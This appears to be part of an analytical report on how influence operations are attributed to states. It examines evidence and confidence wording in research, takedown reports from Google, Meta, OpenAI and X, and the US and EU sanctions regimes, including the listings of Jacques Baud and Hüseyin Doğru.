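The contextual grade is the easiest to challenge. Smith and colleagues explain that they counted incidents as pro-Kremlin because of their arguments and the channels that carried them. They then present the match between those arguments and Russian state messaging as evidence of Russian involvement. But they used that match to select the incidents, so it cannot also show that Russia was involved.

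The technical evidence has a similar problem. For channels posing as Ukrainian, the 2024 study took Russian affiliation mainly from lists kept by Ukraine's military intelligence and security services, along with data from other organisations. The study therefore started with the link to the Russian state rather than finding it, and relied mainly on a government at war with Russia. The Ukrainian agencies may well be right, and they may have intercepts to prove it. Osavul flagged the 223 bots, and the study gives no error rate for its flags.

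The 2024 study described reposts within one to three minutes in a single network of channels that posed as local outlets in Zaporizhzhia and Dnipro. The 2026 report describes the same interval in several channels across 50 incidents and calls it "a strong indicator" of automation. Some of the corruption channels were probably automated, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis's data showed that ordinary Telegram channels relaying war news can be just as fast.

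The best evidence comes from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia, which published 11 tasks about Ukrainian corruption in six months, with ready-made comments for followers to paste under Ukrainian posts. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 comments that, according to Smith and colleagues, matched the channel's templates. This is good evidence that some of the comments were arranged, but nothing in the case shows whether patriotic volunteers or a ministry runs the channel.

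Many of the messages also had an honest origin. The incidents included a genuine opinion poll, in which about 80 per cent of Ukrainians held President Zelenskyy responsible for corruption, and a soldier's wife's complaint about extortion in the army, which drew 4.47 million views. *More than 40% of posts about corruption and anti-corruption are disinformation*, by Ukraine's own anti-corruption agency (NACP), acknowledges that talk of corruption largely reflects a real and acute problem. The seven main storylines account for 3,953 messages, about 3 per cent of those collected, and some of these must have come from people who were just angry.

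Smith and colleagues call their three types of evidence independent, but all three rest largely on one dataset, one company's software and one government's judgement about which channels are Russian. They say the evidence rules out "purely organic or rogue-actor explanations". Their case against a purely organic explanation is convincing, but they never properly consider organised sympathisers whom no official directs, who would be neither organic nor rogue officials. Palmertz calls drawing strong conclusions from weak or ambiguous signals "overattribution", and warns that analysts who expect interference are especially prone to confirmation bias.

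The evidence supports high confidence only that several networks acted by arrangement, some of them posed as Ukrainian, and Russian state media encouraged the theme. The word "shaped" is plausible, but "coordinated" does not meet Smith and colleagues' own test, which requires shared information, contracts or technical support. They had direct evidence of none of these. There is also little reason to think that 86 incidents chosen by subject were one campaign that should get a single grade.

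The conclusion may still be true. Russia was invading Ukraine and had a clear motive to coordinate such a network. The 2024 study asserts that Russian special services control several of the channels, and the Centre for Strategic Communication's *Russians Spread New PSYOP Discrediting Ukraine for “Total” Corruption* describes producers receiving "fresh instructions from Moscow". If those claims are right, "state-coordinated" is too weak a description. But the 2026 assessment doesn't rely on them, and readers can't check them.

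### Confidence is not probability

Microsoft attributes influence operations using public data and sometimes its own, and grades its confidence as low, moderate or high. High confidence generally means that the information is good or the question allows a solid judgement, though the judgement could still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher grade. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, too fragmentary or from sources that cause significant concern. Microsoft took these grades from a 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran and attaches no percentages to them.

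The grades rate the evidence. For probability, ODNI has a separate scale of seven bands, each with its own words.

| Probability | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely |
| 20–45% | Unlikely |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance |
| 55–80% | Likely |
| 80–95% | Very likely |
| 95–99% | Almost certain |

Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. According to the US National Intelligence University, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which used confidence language without explaining it, Congress ordered checks on how agencies express uncertainty.

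Likelihood and confidence are separate, and one can be high when the other is not. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50 per cent. Suppose that nine in ten covert campaigns against Ukraine are Russian. A new campaign that nobody has examined is 90 per cent likely to be Russian, but confidence in that judgement is low because there is no evidence about this particular campaign. If nobody looks further, the one campaign in ten that isn't Russian will be blamed on Russia too. In the corruption case, much of the 80 per cent could come from this sort of background knowledge.

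Smith and colleagues blur the distinction in a table that matches several scales to numbers from 0 to 100. It matches 60–79 with "likely" on a scale of probability words, "reliable" on a scale for rating sources and "high confidence" on Microsoft's scale. It gives Microsoft five grades, including "very high", although they say that Microsoft uses three. The table makes it easy to read these numbers as probabilities. On that reading, between 21 and 40 of every 100 accusations made with high confidence would be wrong, and ODNI would call such judgements only "likely".

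The corruption case does not follow the table either. Its "high (≥80%)" would be "very high" there, and elsewhere in the assessment the figure is called a "likelihood". A minister who reads the summary can't tell whether the analysts have excellent evidence or think Russia is the obvious suspect. One sentence giving the probability and another describing the evidence and its gaps would fix this.

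### Scoring the accusation

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which sent Twitter the 40,000 names in the Indian case, also keeps a public scorecard of accusations of foreign interference made by others. *Making sense of foreign interference claims* (2020) introduced its Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker with 65 cases involving 17 countries. The version for the 2024 US election began with more than 40 cases, nearly half of them announcements or actions by US government and intelligence agencies.

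As DFRLab (2024) explains, each accusation earns a point for every one of 18 statements that is true of it.

- Five concern the accuser's credibility, such as having no financial interest in the outcome and no record of spreading falsehoods.
- Three concern bias, which the 2024 version calls objectivity, such as a headline that matches the findings.
- Five concern evidence, such as describing the operation's methods and using information that only the accuser could have.
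- Five concern transparency, such as publishing the data, admitting limitations and having outside corroboration.

A separate scale from one to six measures how far the operation spread. It says nothing about who ran it.

The checklist is useful to a journalist with an hour to decide whether to report an accusation, and it would have exposed the weaknesses of a secret list like Hamilton 68's. But the total measures how well a claim is presented, so a false claim can score highly. One of the evidence points goes to accusations that identify the actors and states responsible. Twitter would not have earned it, because it declined to tie the 418 accounts definitively to the Internet Research Agency, although it was right to be cautious. The corruption case would earn at least four of the five evidence points, for describing the tactics, counting the views, naming Russia and explaining its aims,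 without any document connecting the operators to Moscow.

All 18 points also carry equal weight. A company that relies on login records earns a point for having exclusive information but loses one because others can't replicate the finding from public sources. DFRLab found platforms' attributions more evidence-driven than those of US agencies and officials, though some of the government attributions rest on confidential material. That is a fair comparison of what each side publishes, but it can't show which side is more often right.

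### What a flag adds

In the framework, a classifier's flag is behavioural evidence, which mainly helps show whether the accounts act alike. It can also point to an older network that behaved the same way, but that lead is only as reliable as the older network's attribution.

A flag is most useful for helping investigators decide where to look, and is much weaker evidence of who runs the network. Suppose that among fake networks attacking the gas terminal, commercial operators are three times as common as state-run ones. If the detector catches both equally often, the probability that a state runs a flagged fake network is still 25 per cent, however high the detector's score.

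Suppose investigators find a contract in which a foreign ministry pays the operators for political work. If such contracts turn up in 40 per cent of state-run cases and 1 per cent of commercial ones, starting odds of one to three that the network is state-run become 40 to three, a probability of 93 per cent. Investigators will find no contract in the other 60 per cent of state-run cases, and will have to decide how much to say without one.

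## What do companies show in their takedown reports?

Even when a company has found no contract, it can usually say where a network seems to have run from, and many takedown reports say little more than that. The reports word this claim differently, and some show far more of the evidence than others.

### From "linked to" to "very likely originated in"

Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) has the shortest entries. Each gives the number of YouTube channels, blogs or web domains, the languages, and whom the content praised or attacked. Of the 34 entries for April, 21 describe a campaign as "linked to" a country and 13 name no country. One of the 13 covers 27 channels in Tagalog that both supported and criticised the Philippine government. The April and May entries include no evidence, confidence level or audience figures.

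"Linked to" has no consistent meaning in Google's takedown reports. In April Google linked 505 channels to a Russian consulting firm, which is a claim about who ran them. In June it described 14 channels as linked to Canada. They praised Canada and criticised the United Kingdom, but few readers will conclude that the Canadian government ran them. Many will assume, however, that the Venezuelan government ran 43 channels described as linked to Venezuela and supportive of it. The April list also has two blogs "linked to China" and 1,763 channels "linked to the People's Republic of China (PRC)", without making clear whether the longer name means that the state was responsible.

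TikTok has published similar lists, with the country it thinks each network operated from, the audience it targeted and its number of followers. Meta states a network's country of origin separately from any claim about who ran it. Microsoft adds its confidence grades and gives groups code names. It gave the name Storm-1516 to a pro-Russian campaign that Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed in December 2023. Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number for groups it has not yet fully identified, so analysts can discuss a campaign before anyone knows who runs it.

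OpenAI uses adverbs to show how sure it is of a network's origin. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), it wrote that two groups of ChatGPT accounts "likely" originated in China. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), it wrote that another group "very likely" originated in Russia. On the US intelligence scale, "likely" would mean 55–80 per cent and "very likely" 80–95 per cent, but OpenAI did not define the terms in either report or grade the quality of its evidence separately.

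OpenAI was also somewhat careful about saying who gave the orders. It tied one of the June campaigns to a contractor for Chinese provincial governments and wrote that the activity "appears consistent with" a commercial ecosystem that supports the priorities of the party and state. That wording would be true even if the company ran the campaign unasked in the hope of selling the service, though it could be read as a claim that the state was involved. For the other June campaign, OpenAI wrote that it "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation".

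### What OpenAI can see

An AI company sees operators preparing their posts, so it has evidence that outsiders lack. One of the June campaigns, named "Data Center Bandwagon" by OpenAI, blamed AI data centres for rising household electricity bills. Its operators wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, asked mainly for comments in English, and used VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from China. They also asked for comic strips about a power grid operator's capacity auction, in which the grid operator pays generators to be available in future. OpenAI found the images on X next to links to genuine news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction. Because ChatGPT had made those images for these users, finding them on X ties the users to the X accounts much more firmly than a similarity score could.

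OpenAI had weaker evidence about another set of X accounts, which falsely claimed that thieves had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT. OpenAI connected them to its second June campaign because they repeatedly amplified that campaign's accounts, and because accounts from both sets had quoted the same post within a few hours. It checked the other accounts that quoted the post, and all of them looked inauthentic. This check was sensible, but OpenAI was judging accounts that had attacked it. It was more cautious about a possible link to an older operation, based on a shared image, and called this evidence "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

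The August case concerned the International Burke Institute, a website that claimed to be an expert community in Israel. OpenAI sampled 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition government "the Svetofor coalition", after the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but said it could not determine their relationship with the operators in Russia. Without that statement, a reader might take them for Russian agents.

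In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a research centre in Latin America that Russians appeared to control through an invented woman. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the local staff "conducted research tasks in good faith". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and that OpenAI shared information about the case with the authorities. If OpenAI shared the staff's names, it should also have shared its finding that they acted in good faith.

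OpenAI rates an operation's spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for activity that stays in one place, to Category Six. It put the June campaigns in Category One, the August campaign at the low end of Category Three, and the Latin American operation in Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. Operators have a reason to exaggerate when they report to their bosses. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated the impact of the campaigns the operators mentioned. It found that campaigns placing stories in established news outlets seemed to have reached more people than those relying on fake accounts.

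The June and August reports don't include a full list of accounts, an estimate of how many bans might be wrong or any information about appeals. Companies do admit mistakes elsewhere, usually when they affect someone prominent. In autumn 2026, Meta's systems restricted the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, the No Kings protest coalition in the United States and a Senate candidate in Florida, and each time Meta blamed an error (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*).

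The Florida candidate, Angie Nixon, lost her campaign's Instagram page for Latino voters during a rally a week before the election. Instagram told her that the account, or activity on it, had broken its standards on "account integrity". Carbonaro (2026) reports in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that the notice gave her until 25 April 2027 to appeal, almost six months after the vote. The page was back by the next morning. Instagram had not accused her of working for a foreign state, but a genuine organiser caught in a network takedown might be given just as little information.

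### Twitter's archives and X's announcements

Twitter used to let outsiders check its work. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, it gave a research consortium the posts of six inauthentic networks that had targeted the US midterms. Twitter had connected three of the networks to China and three to Iran. On 1 November, the Stanford Internet Observatory and DFRLab published their analysis, which covered the limits of Twitter's attribution.

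The networks posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them, or 84 per cent, got no likes. DiResta, who worked on the analysis, recalls that real Americans still dominated the conversations the networks were trying to enter. The researchers also found some of the Iranian accounts endorsing left-wing candidates on Reddit, which Twitter could not have seen from its own data. The observatory published more than 70 such analyses between 2019 and 2024, and some supported the platform's description of a network while others did not.

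On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts involved in influence operations" and identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. It said 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate", described the posts and showed a few screenshots. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X gave no further detail about the operators, their ties to China, their reach or what the other accounts were doing. It was also unclear whether X had removed the accounts, because it said only that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy.

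Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, reconstructed part of what was missing. He searched Clemson's data on suspended X accounts for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Linvill believes X probably suspended them before they could gather a following. Searching for one hashtag may not find all 200 accounts, and it doesn't cover the other 199,800. Still, the activity seems to have ended in January, and X didn't announce it until late August.

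The network was probably not a new discovery either. OpenAI had published the same hashtag in June, and according to TechSpot, at least two of X's example images had appeared in a similar OpenAI report that month. DiResta thinks part of the network looks the same. If so, the two reports are not independent evidence of Chinese interference.

X gave little detail about the 13,000 accounts it suspended in October. It said it found them through "proactive sweeps and investigations" and that they used fake identities to post about candidates "across the political spectrum". Sunil reports that X did not disclose how many it linked to Iran, China and Russia. At the 99.8 per cent precision X reported to the EU, 26 of the accounts would be genuine and wrongly suspended, but if one flag in ten was wrong, the figure would be 1,300. Outsiders don't have the data to tell which is closer.

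| Report | Wording | What readers can examine | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, August 2026 | Networks "originated from" a country; some operators named | Case studies; technical clues on GitHub, a public code-sharing site | Usually the number of followers, sometimes advertising spending |
| Google, April and May 2026 | "Linked to" a country, or no country | Channel counts and a line about the content | Not given |
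| OpenAI, June 2026 | "Likely originated in China" | Descriptions of prompts and work reports; screenshots | Category One |
| Twitter, October 2022 | Three networks connected to China, three to Iran | The posts, for approved researchers | Counted by the researchers |
| X, August 2026 | "Suspected Chinese" | A few screenshots | Not given |

### Bots as an argument against residents

Politicians were blaming China for opposition to data centres before X's announcement. The University of Georgia's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that in June Senator Tom Cotton asked the acting attorney general to investigate Chinese influence on public opinion. Republican leaders of a House committee wrote to the White House and the FBI about foreign campaigns. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, had said places trying to build data centres were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda.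 A report claimed that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists were working together to stop construction. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) found little direct evidence in the report, and several of the groups named in it denied having any Chinese funding.

OpenAI's June report gave these politicians a real Chinese operation to cite. OpenAI wrote that the operators had tried to exploit existing concerns about energy prices, but that it had found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" and the operation had not appeared to shift public opinion. That month, Linvill said of a coordinated Chinese effort, "We haven't found much."

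X's announcement gave a much larger number without these qualifications. The next day, the headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) blamed a national mood on 200 accounts with an unknown audience, though the article itself was more careful and described the organic opposition as "very real". In Alabama, Senator Tommy Tuberville, the Republican candidate for governor, had been saying that China was partly influencing opposition to data centres, and Alabama Daily News reported his remarks alongside X's finding. DiResta writes that politicians were describing 200 accounts in a larger network as 200,000 Chinese accounts manufacturing opposition.

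Polls make that implausible. In early August, 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since a survey in February and March, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The posts that Linvill found date from January, before the earlier survey, and hardly anyone saw them, so they are a poor explanation for the later rise. Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, pointed out that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of New York agreed on the issue, and he thought a Chinese operation was unlikely to be the reason.

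Real opponents of a project can be harmed even if no platform flags them. If 200 foreign bots had posted about the gas terminal, and the developer told the town council that the protest was a foreign campaign, the chair of the residents' association would have no suspended account to appeal about and no notice to answer. Her best defence would be the number of people who saw the bots' posts, but the platform may be the only one with that figure.

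X and OpenAI also had a stake, because Musk's AI businesses and OpenAI's depend on data centres. Their findings may still be true, and Clemson's data confirm that at least some of the accounts existed, but somebody without a stake needed to check the companies' choice of which details to publish. DiResta has a stake too, because she is defending the kind of work that her former team did, but the tweet counts she cites come from a published analysis of data that Twitter had released.

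### What secrecy protects

Operators study the platforms that try to detect them. In one of the work reports that OpenAI found in June, operators had analysed Facebook's groups, advertising tools, recommendation systems and reporting mechanisms. They planned to create backup accounts and keep the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not detect the coordination. Operators this thorough will probably read takedown reports too. After OpenAI published the "Svetofor" mistake, any Russian operator could add a check for literal translations. The operators in that case had already told ChatGPT to hide linguistic clues.

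Operators also learn from losing their accounts, even when the company publishes little. Meta reports that the people behind Doppelganger, a persistent Russian campaign, moved from one high-volume operation to several smaller ones after years of defensive pressure. Losing accounts would be reason enough for that change, even if Meta had published nothing about them. Operators can learn from a published report how they were caught, so companies have a good reason to withhold the particular signal that exposed a network. They have a much weaker reason to withhold the network's size, its audience, the country they suspect, or how sure they are.

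Privacy is a separate reason to withhold evidence, because login records, payments and prompts may belong to someone innocent. If Facebook had published an archive of its 2020 Tunisian takedown that included the musicians' accounts, anyone could have found their names in a list of political manipulators. Publishing even correctly identified fake accounts can expose real people. *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, traced profile pictures in a Chinese network to the LinkedIn pages of Americans who had nothing to do with it.

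The same analysis shows how outsiders can use a published list of accounts. In November 2023 Meta publicly named 90 X accounts connected to networks it had removed from its own platforms. X had removed four of them by 16 February 2024, when the Washington Post wrote about them. About 12 days later it suspended 81 more, leaving five. Stanford's researchers used the list to find another 21 accounts that seemed to belong to the Chinese network. They acknowledged that X might have disagreed with Meta's findings or responded in a way outsiders couldn't see. But if Meta had sent the list to X privately, neither the newspaper nor the researchers could have asked why the accounts were still there.

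### Checks that keep the details closed

Companies could share data with vetted researchers without making it public. Meta already gives qualified researchers data from the networks it removes, through an archive in its Content Library, a research tool, according to disinfocode.eu, the website of the EU's disinformation code. Researchers with access to posts can count likes, look for genuine users among the accounts and test whether the accounts really behaved alike. Twitter's releases did not include login and device records, so researchers had much less evidence for checking the country. The company decides which networks go into such an archive, and researchers could miss a pattern of mistakes if it left out the cases it had reversed.

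An outside auditor could check the evidence that the reports leave out. The auditor could draw 20 networks at random from a year's takedowns and examine the login and payment records on the company's premises. For each network, the auditor would judge the five claims separately before reading the company's conclusion, then publish only the totals. If the records supported the named country in 18 of the 20 cases, publishing that total would inform the public without helping operators. It would not give a precise error rate, because with a sample that small the true share could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. The auditor would also need to be free to publish a bad result, which is harder if the company can choose a different auditor next year.

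To protect open investigations, a company could release the posts to researchers at once and the technical evidence after a fixed period, unless an auditor agreed that publication would still endanger an investigation. The first step need not take long. In 2022 the researchers published six days after Twitter's release and a week before the vote. X could have followed the same timetable with its 13,000 accounts, which it announced nearly three weeks before the 2026 midterms.

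X seems to have had little to protect by leaving out the audience figures in August. The posts were seven months old, OpenAI had already published some of the images, and the operators could see for themselves that nobody had liked them. X's announcement had 3.2 million views within days. Americans arguing about data centres would have been the people most likely to learn something from a sentence saying that the posts dated from January and had almost no readers.

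## What must a government show before it imposes sanctions?

Government sanctions can have more serious consequences than X's suspension of 13,000 accounts before the midterms. A person placed on a sanctions list, a step called a listing or designation, can lose the use of their money, their work and their freedom to travel. The United States and the European Union both list people for taking part in influence operations, but they require different evidence, and their courts check it differently.

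### What a listing does

*Legal Opinion* (2025), by the law professors Colneric and Miron, sets out the EU's sanctions on people accused of helping Russia to destabilise other countries. Member states must refuse entry to sanctioned people other than their own citizens. Banks must freeze everything a sanctioned person owns or controls. Nobody in the EU may give that person money or anything else of economic value, even indirectly, or knowingly help them get round the ban. National authorities can release frozen money for necessities such as food, rent, medicine and lawyers' fees.

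Hüseyin Doğru, a German-born journalist who founded the video outlet Red, has lived under these rules since May 2025. Germany's central bank allowed him €506 a month, and his own bank sometimes blocked even that, according to Butylin (2026), *The EU Continues Its "Witch Hunt"*, a Berliner Zeitung report that the Russian state-owned site InoSMI published in translation. His wife regained access to her account only after a Cologne court issued an urgent order. WSWS (2025), a socialist news site that opposes the sanctions, reports that the newspaper junge Welt asked about hiring him and that Germany's economics ministry considered it a criminal offence to do so.

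Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss army colonel living in Brussels, cannot freely draw his pension. Swissinfo's *EU extends sanctions against Jacques Baud* reports that a humanitarian exemption gave him access to his Belgian account from mid-March to the end of June 2026. He applied for another exemption in early May. The Belgian authorities granted it in early October, but by mid-October he still had no access.

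Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, argued in a letter to members of the European Parliament that the listings do not affect property rights, because the EU freezes assets and does not confiscate them (Kallas, 2026). Baud still owned his pension, but at 71 he had been unable to spend it for more than three months.

An American sanctions listing blocks property that is in the United States or held by American people or companies. Banks in other countries often drop listed customers too, because so many dollar payments pass through American banks.

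### The American standard

American sanctions usually start with an executive order, in which the president declares a national emergency and describes who may be sanctioned. One order, from September 2018, covers people who have engaged in, sponsored or concealed foreign interference in a US election. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then decides who fits the description. It needs only "reason to believe" that someone does, which is generally understood to be a lower standard than the balance of probabilities. OFAC gives no warning, because the target could then move the money.

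A listed person can ask OFAC to reconsider, or sue. The judge asks whether OFAC acted arbitrarily and whether its file contains evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate, so OFAC can win even if the judge would have reached a different conclusion. The file can include press reports, hearsay and classified material that the judge reads without showing it to the person suing.

In February 2004 OFAC froze the assets of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation in Oregon, a branch of a Saudi charity, while it investigated, and in September it listed the foundation for supporting terrorism. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court found that OFAC had given the foundation only one of its three reasons and left it to guess at the others. The court allowed OFAC to use classified evidence but required it to reduce the unfairness where it could, such as by writing an unclassified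 summary or showing the material to a lawyer with a security clearance. It also held that OFAC should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets.

The court upheld the listing anyway. It found enough evidence that a listed man controlled the foundation and that the foundation had supported other listed people as a branch of the Saudi charity, so it concluded that proper notice would not have changed the result. But this reasoning relied on a file that the foundation had never had a proper chance to dispute. The foundation was the party most likely to notice any mistake in the classified evidence, and it had not seen that evidence.

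The court did rule that a local group, the Multicultural Association of Southern Oregon, had a constitutional right to campaign jointly with the foundation. The German economics ministry took a much stricter view when a newspaper wanted to employ Doğru, although a salary gives a listed person money, which a joint campaign need not do.

### The European standard

In the EU, ministers from the member states add people to the sanctions list by unanimous vote in the Council. A single government can start the process. Brussels Signal's *European geopolitical analysts sanctioned for claiming Ukraine and NATO triggered Russian reaction* (2025) reports that France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, claimed credit for listing Baud and a French commentator, Xavier Moreau. The Council does not need a judge's approval beforehand, but if a listed person sues, it has to defend its reasons with evidence.

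That rule comes largely from the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 the EU froze his assets because a United Nations committee had named him as an associate of Osama bin Laden's network. The EU's top court annulled the listing in 2008 because nobody had told him the reasons for it. The European Commission then sent him the UN's summary of the reasons and listed him again. In the second case, *Kadi II* (2013), the court held that the authority must tell a listed person the reasons, let them respond, and consider the response.

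The court also held that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons has a "sufficiently solid factual basis". The authority has to prove its case rather than leave the listed person to disprove it. If the authority wants to keep evidence secret for security reasons, the judges decide whether secrecy is justified. They can accept a summary instead, and can give less weight to evidence the person had no chance to answer. Kadi had denied the allegations, the EU produced no evidence to support them, and he won.

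| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OFAC, under a president's order | The Council, unanimously |
| What the person can learn | The legal ground, usually with a press release; an unclassified summary where possible | A published statement of reasons; the evidence behind it, on request |
| Secret evidence | The judge may rely on it without the person seeing it | The judge checks the need for secrecy and may discount the evidence |
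| What the court asks | Could a reasonable person find the file adequate? | Do the facts support at least one of the reasons? |

The European test is harder for a government to pass, but it applies only after the assets are frozen. Kadi's final victory came almost 12 years after he was first listed, and nine months after the UN had removed him from its list.

The EU's courts do not always side with the listed person. In November 2026 the top court rejected an appeal by the Russian billionaire German Khan and upheld a finding that there were sufficient grounds to keep him on the list (The Moscow Times, *EU Court Rejects Russian Billionaire German Khan's Sanctions Appeal*, 2026). But Euronews' *Putin's regime not enough to freeze Russia-linked firms, EU rules* (2026) reports a ruling that Russia's autocratic system is not enough to justify freezing the assets of companies linked to Russia.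 The same reasoning would help someone who runs fake accounts from Moscow for a private client, because the state's power to give someone orders does not show that it did.

### Whom the EU lists for influence operations

On 8 October 2024 the Council created a sanctions regime for Russia's destabilising activities, which covers sabotage and cyber-attacks as well as influence operations. To list a commentator under it, the Council has to identify actions or policies attributable to the Russian government that undermine or threaten, for example, democracy in the EU or the security of another country. It then has to show that the person is responsible for those actions or policies, or is implementing, supporting or benefiting from them. One way to meet this second test is by "supporting or otherwise facilitating the use of information manipulation and interference".

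These verbs cover much more than a state-run network. On the scale of state involvement that investigators use, "supporting" could describe someone the state only encouraged, or even someone it never contacted. The Council widened the criterion further in May 2025, and one person speaking alone can now meet it. Colneric and Miron point out that the original text required information manipulation to be "coordinated" and that the Council deleted that word.

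In Doğru's lawsuit, the Council relies on a definition from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, that describes information manipulation as a pattern of behaviour that is mostly not illegal. The EEAS's usual definition also requires the behaviour to be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. If the judges use that definition to interpret the criterion, they could restore the deleted requirement.

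The list has grown quickly. Colneric and Miron counted 47 people on it in October 2025, not all listed for disinformation. The Council added 12 people that December. By 21 April 2026 the regime covered 69 people and 19 entities, according to the EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats*. The latest additions include Pravfond, a foundation that the Russian state founded and finances.

On 16 November, the Council of the EU's *Russia's FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026) announced sanctions on 30 more people and two more entities. FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference. The entities were NoName057(16), a hacker group that the Council put on a separate list for cyber-attacks, and the Social Design Agency, the Moscow public relations company behind the Doppelganger campaign. The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026)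 gives the new total as 111 people and 21 entities.

### An employee and a commentator

The November listings included 24 of the agency's staff. The Council described the agency as a company whose campaigns the Russian presidential administration finances and controls. It also alleged that Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff, must approve the agency's major operations abroad. The Insider (2026), an investigative news site, had obtained the agency's internal documents and its hacked correspondence with the administration. It reported that Kiriyenko had helped start Doppelganger and discussed a propaganda campaign in the West with the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, in spring 2022.

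If the documents are genuine, they are evidence that a state directed the work, which a classifier cannot provide. A hacker could add a forgery to such a collection, so it helps that other governments had reached similar conclusions. In March 2024 the US Treasury listed the agency and Gambashidze for acting on the Russian government's behalf. *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026) reports that US prosecutors named Kiriyenko later that year, when they seized domains they linked to the agency. It also reports that Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the 24 employees. However, some of these governments may have relied on the same documents, so their conclusions can't be counted as independent confirmations.

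Payroll evidence can show that someone worked for a state's contractor, but not how much that person knew or contributed. The 24 include the agency's "chief ideologue", caricaturists, media monitors and a system administrator. The Council says that they helped to develop and run the agency's campaigns against Ukraine and European countries. A caricaturist plainly could have done so, but a system administrator might reply that he only kept the email working, and a court would need to see what his job involved.

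The Council published two sentences of reasons for listing Baud, followed by the legal conclusion. It called him a regular guest on "pro-Russian television and radio programmes" and a mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda, and said he invents conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Ukraine engineered the Russian invasion to get into NATO. It did not mention a payment, an instruction, a Russian official or a fake account. Baud appears under his own name and says he has "never received a single cent from Russia". He also says the Council misread his remarks about the invasion, and that they referred to a 2019 interview with Oleksiy Arestovych, later an adviser to Ukraine's president.

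Other entries in the same decision, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025), contain more about the link to a state or about deception.

| Person | What the Council says they did | What it says connects them to the Russian state |
|---|---|---|
| John Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff in Russia | Ran fake news websites with invented stories and deepfakes | Reports linking him to military intelligence and a Moscow think tank, "suggesting" support and direction |
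| Andrey Sushentsov, an academic | Promoted the Kremlin's view of the war | Runs an institute directly under the foreign ministry |
| Diana Panchenko, a journalist | Imitated news broadcasts; used "inauthentic activity" on X | Ukrainian television carried her content during a Russian cyber-attack; she produced work in occupied regions |
| Xavier Moreau, a businessman with a website | Acted as a mouthpiece; spread conspiracy theories | None stated |
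| Jacques Baud | Acted as a mouthpiece; spread conspiracy theories | None stated |

The Council clearly accuses Dougan of taking part in a covert operation, although "suggesting" is a weak word for its claim about who directs him. It at least accuses Panchenko of deception. Its accusations against Baud and Moreau are essentially about what they said. Platforms such as Facebook stopped defining influence operations by their content because sincere people share it too. The Council's reasons for sanctioning these two men raise the same problem, with much heavier consequences.

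### The argument about commentators

Two members of the European Parliament, Michael von der Schulenburg and Ruth Firmenich, commissioned Colneric and Miron's opinion, dated 31 October 2025. Both members were elected for the party founded by Sahra Wagenknecht, a German politician who opposes sanctions on Russia and has signed a petition for Doğru. The opinion was therefore written for clients who wanted the listings to end, but Colneric and Miron are serious lawyers. Colneric is a former judge of the EU's Court of Justice, and Miron teaches international law at the University of Angers.

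They concluded that the EU had "crossed the Rubicon", according to the *Open Letter* in which members of the parliament protested to António Costa and Kaja Kallas about Baud's listing. They argue that the regime restricts free expression in violation of both European fundamental rights and international law. Butylin reports that they also describe a listing as a kind of civil death and warn that Doğru's case could deter other journalists.

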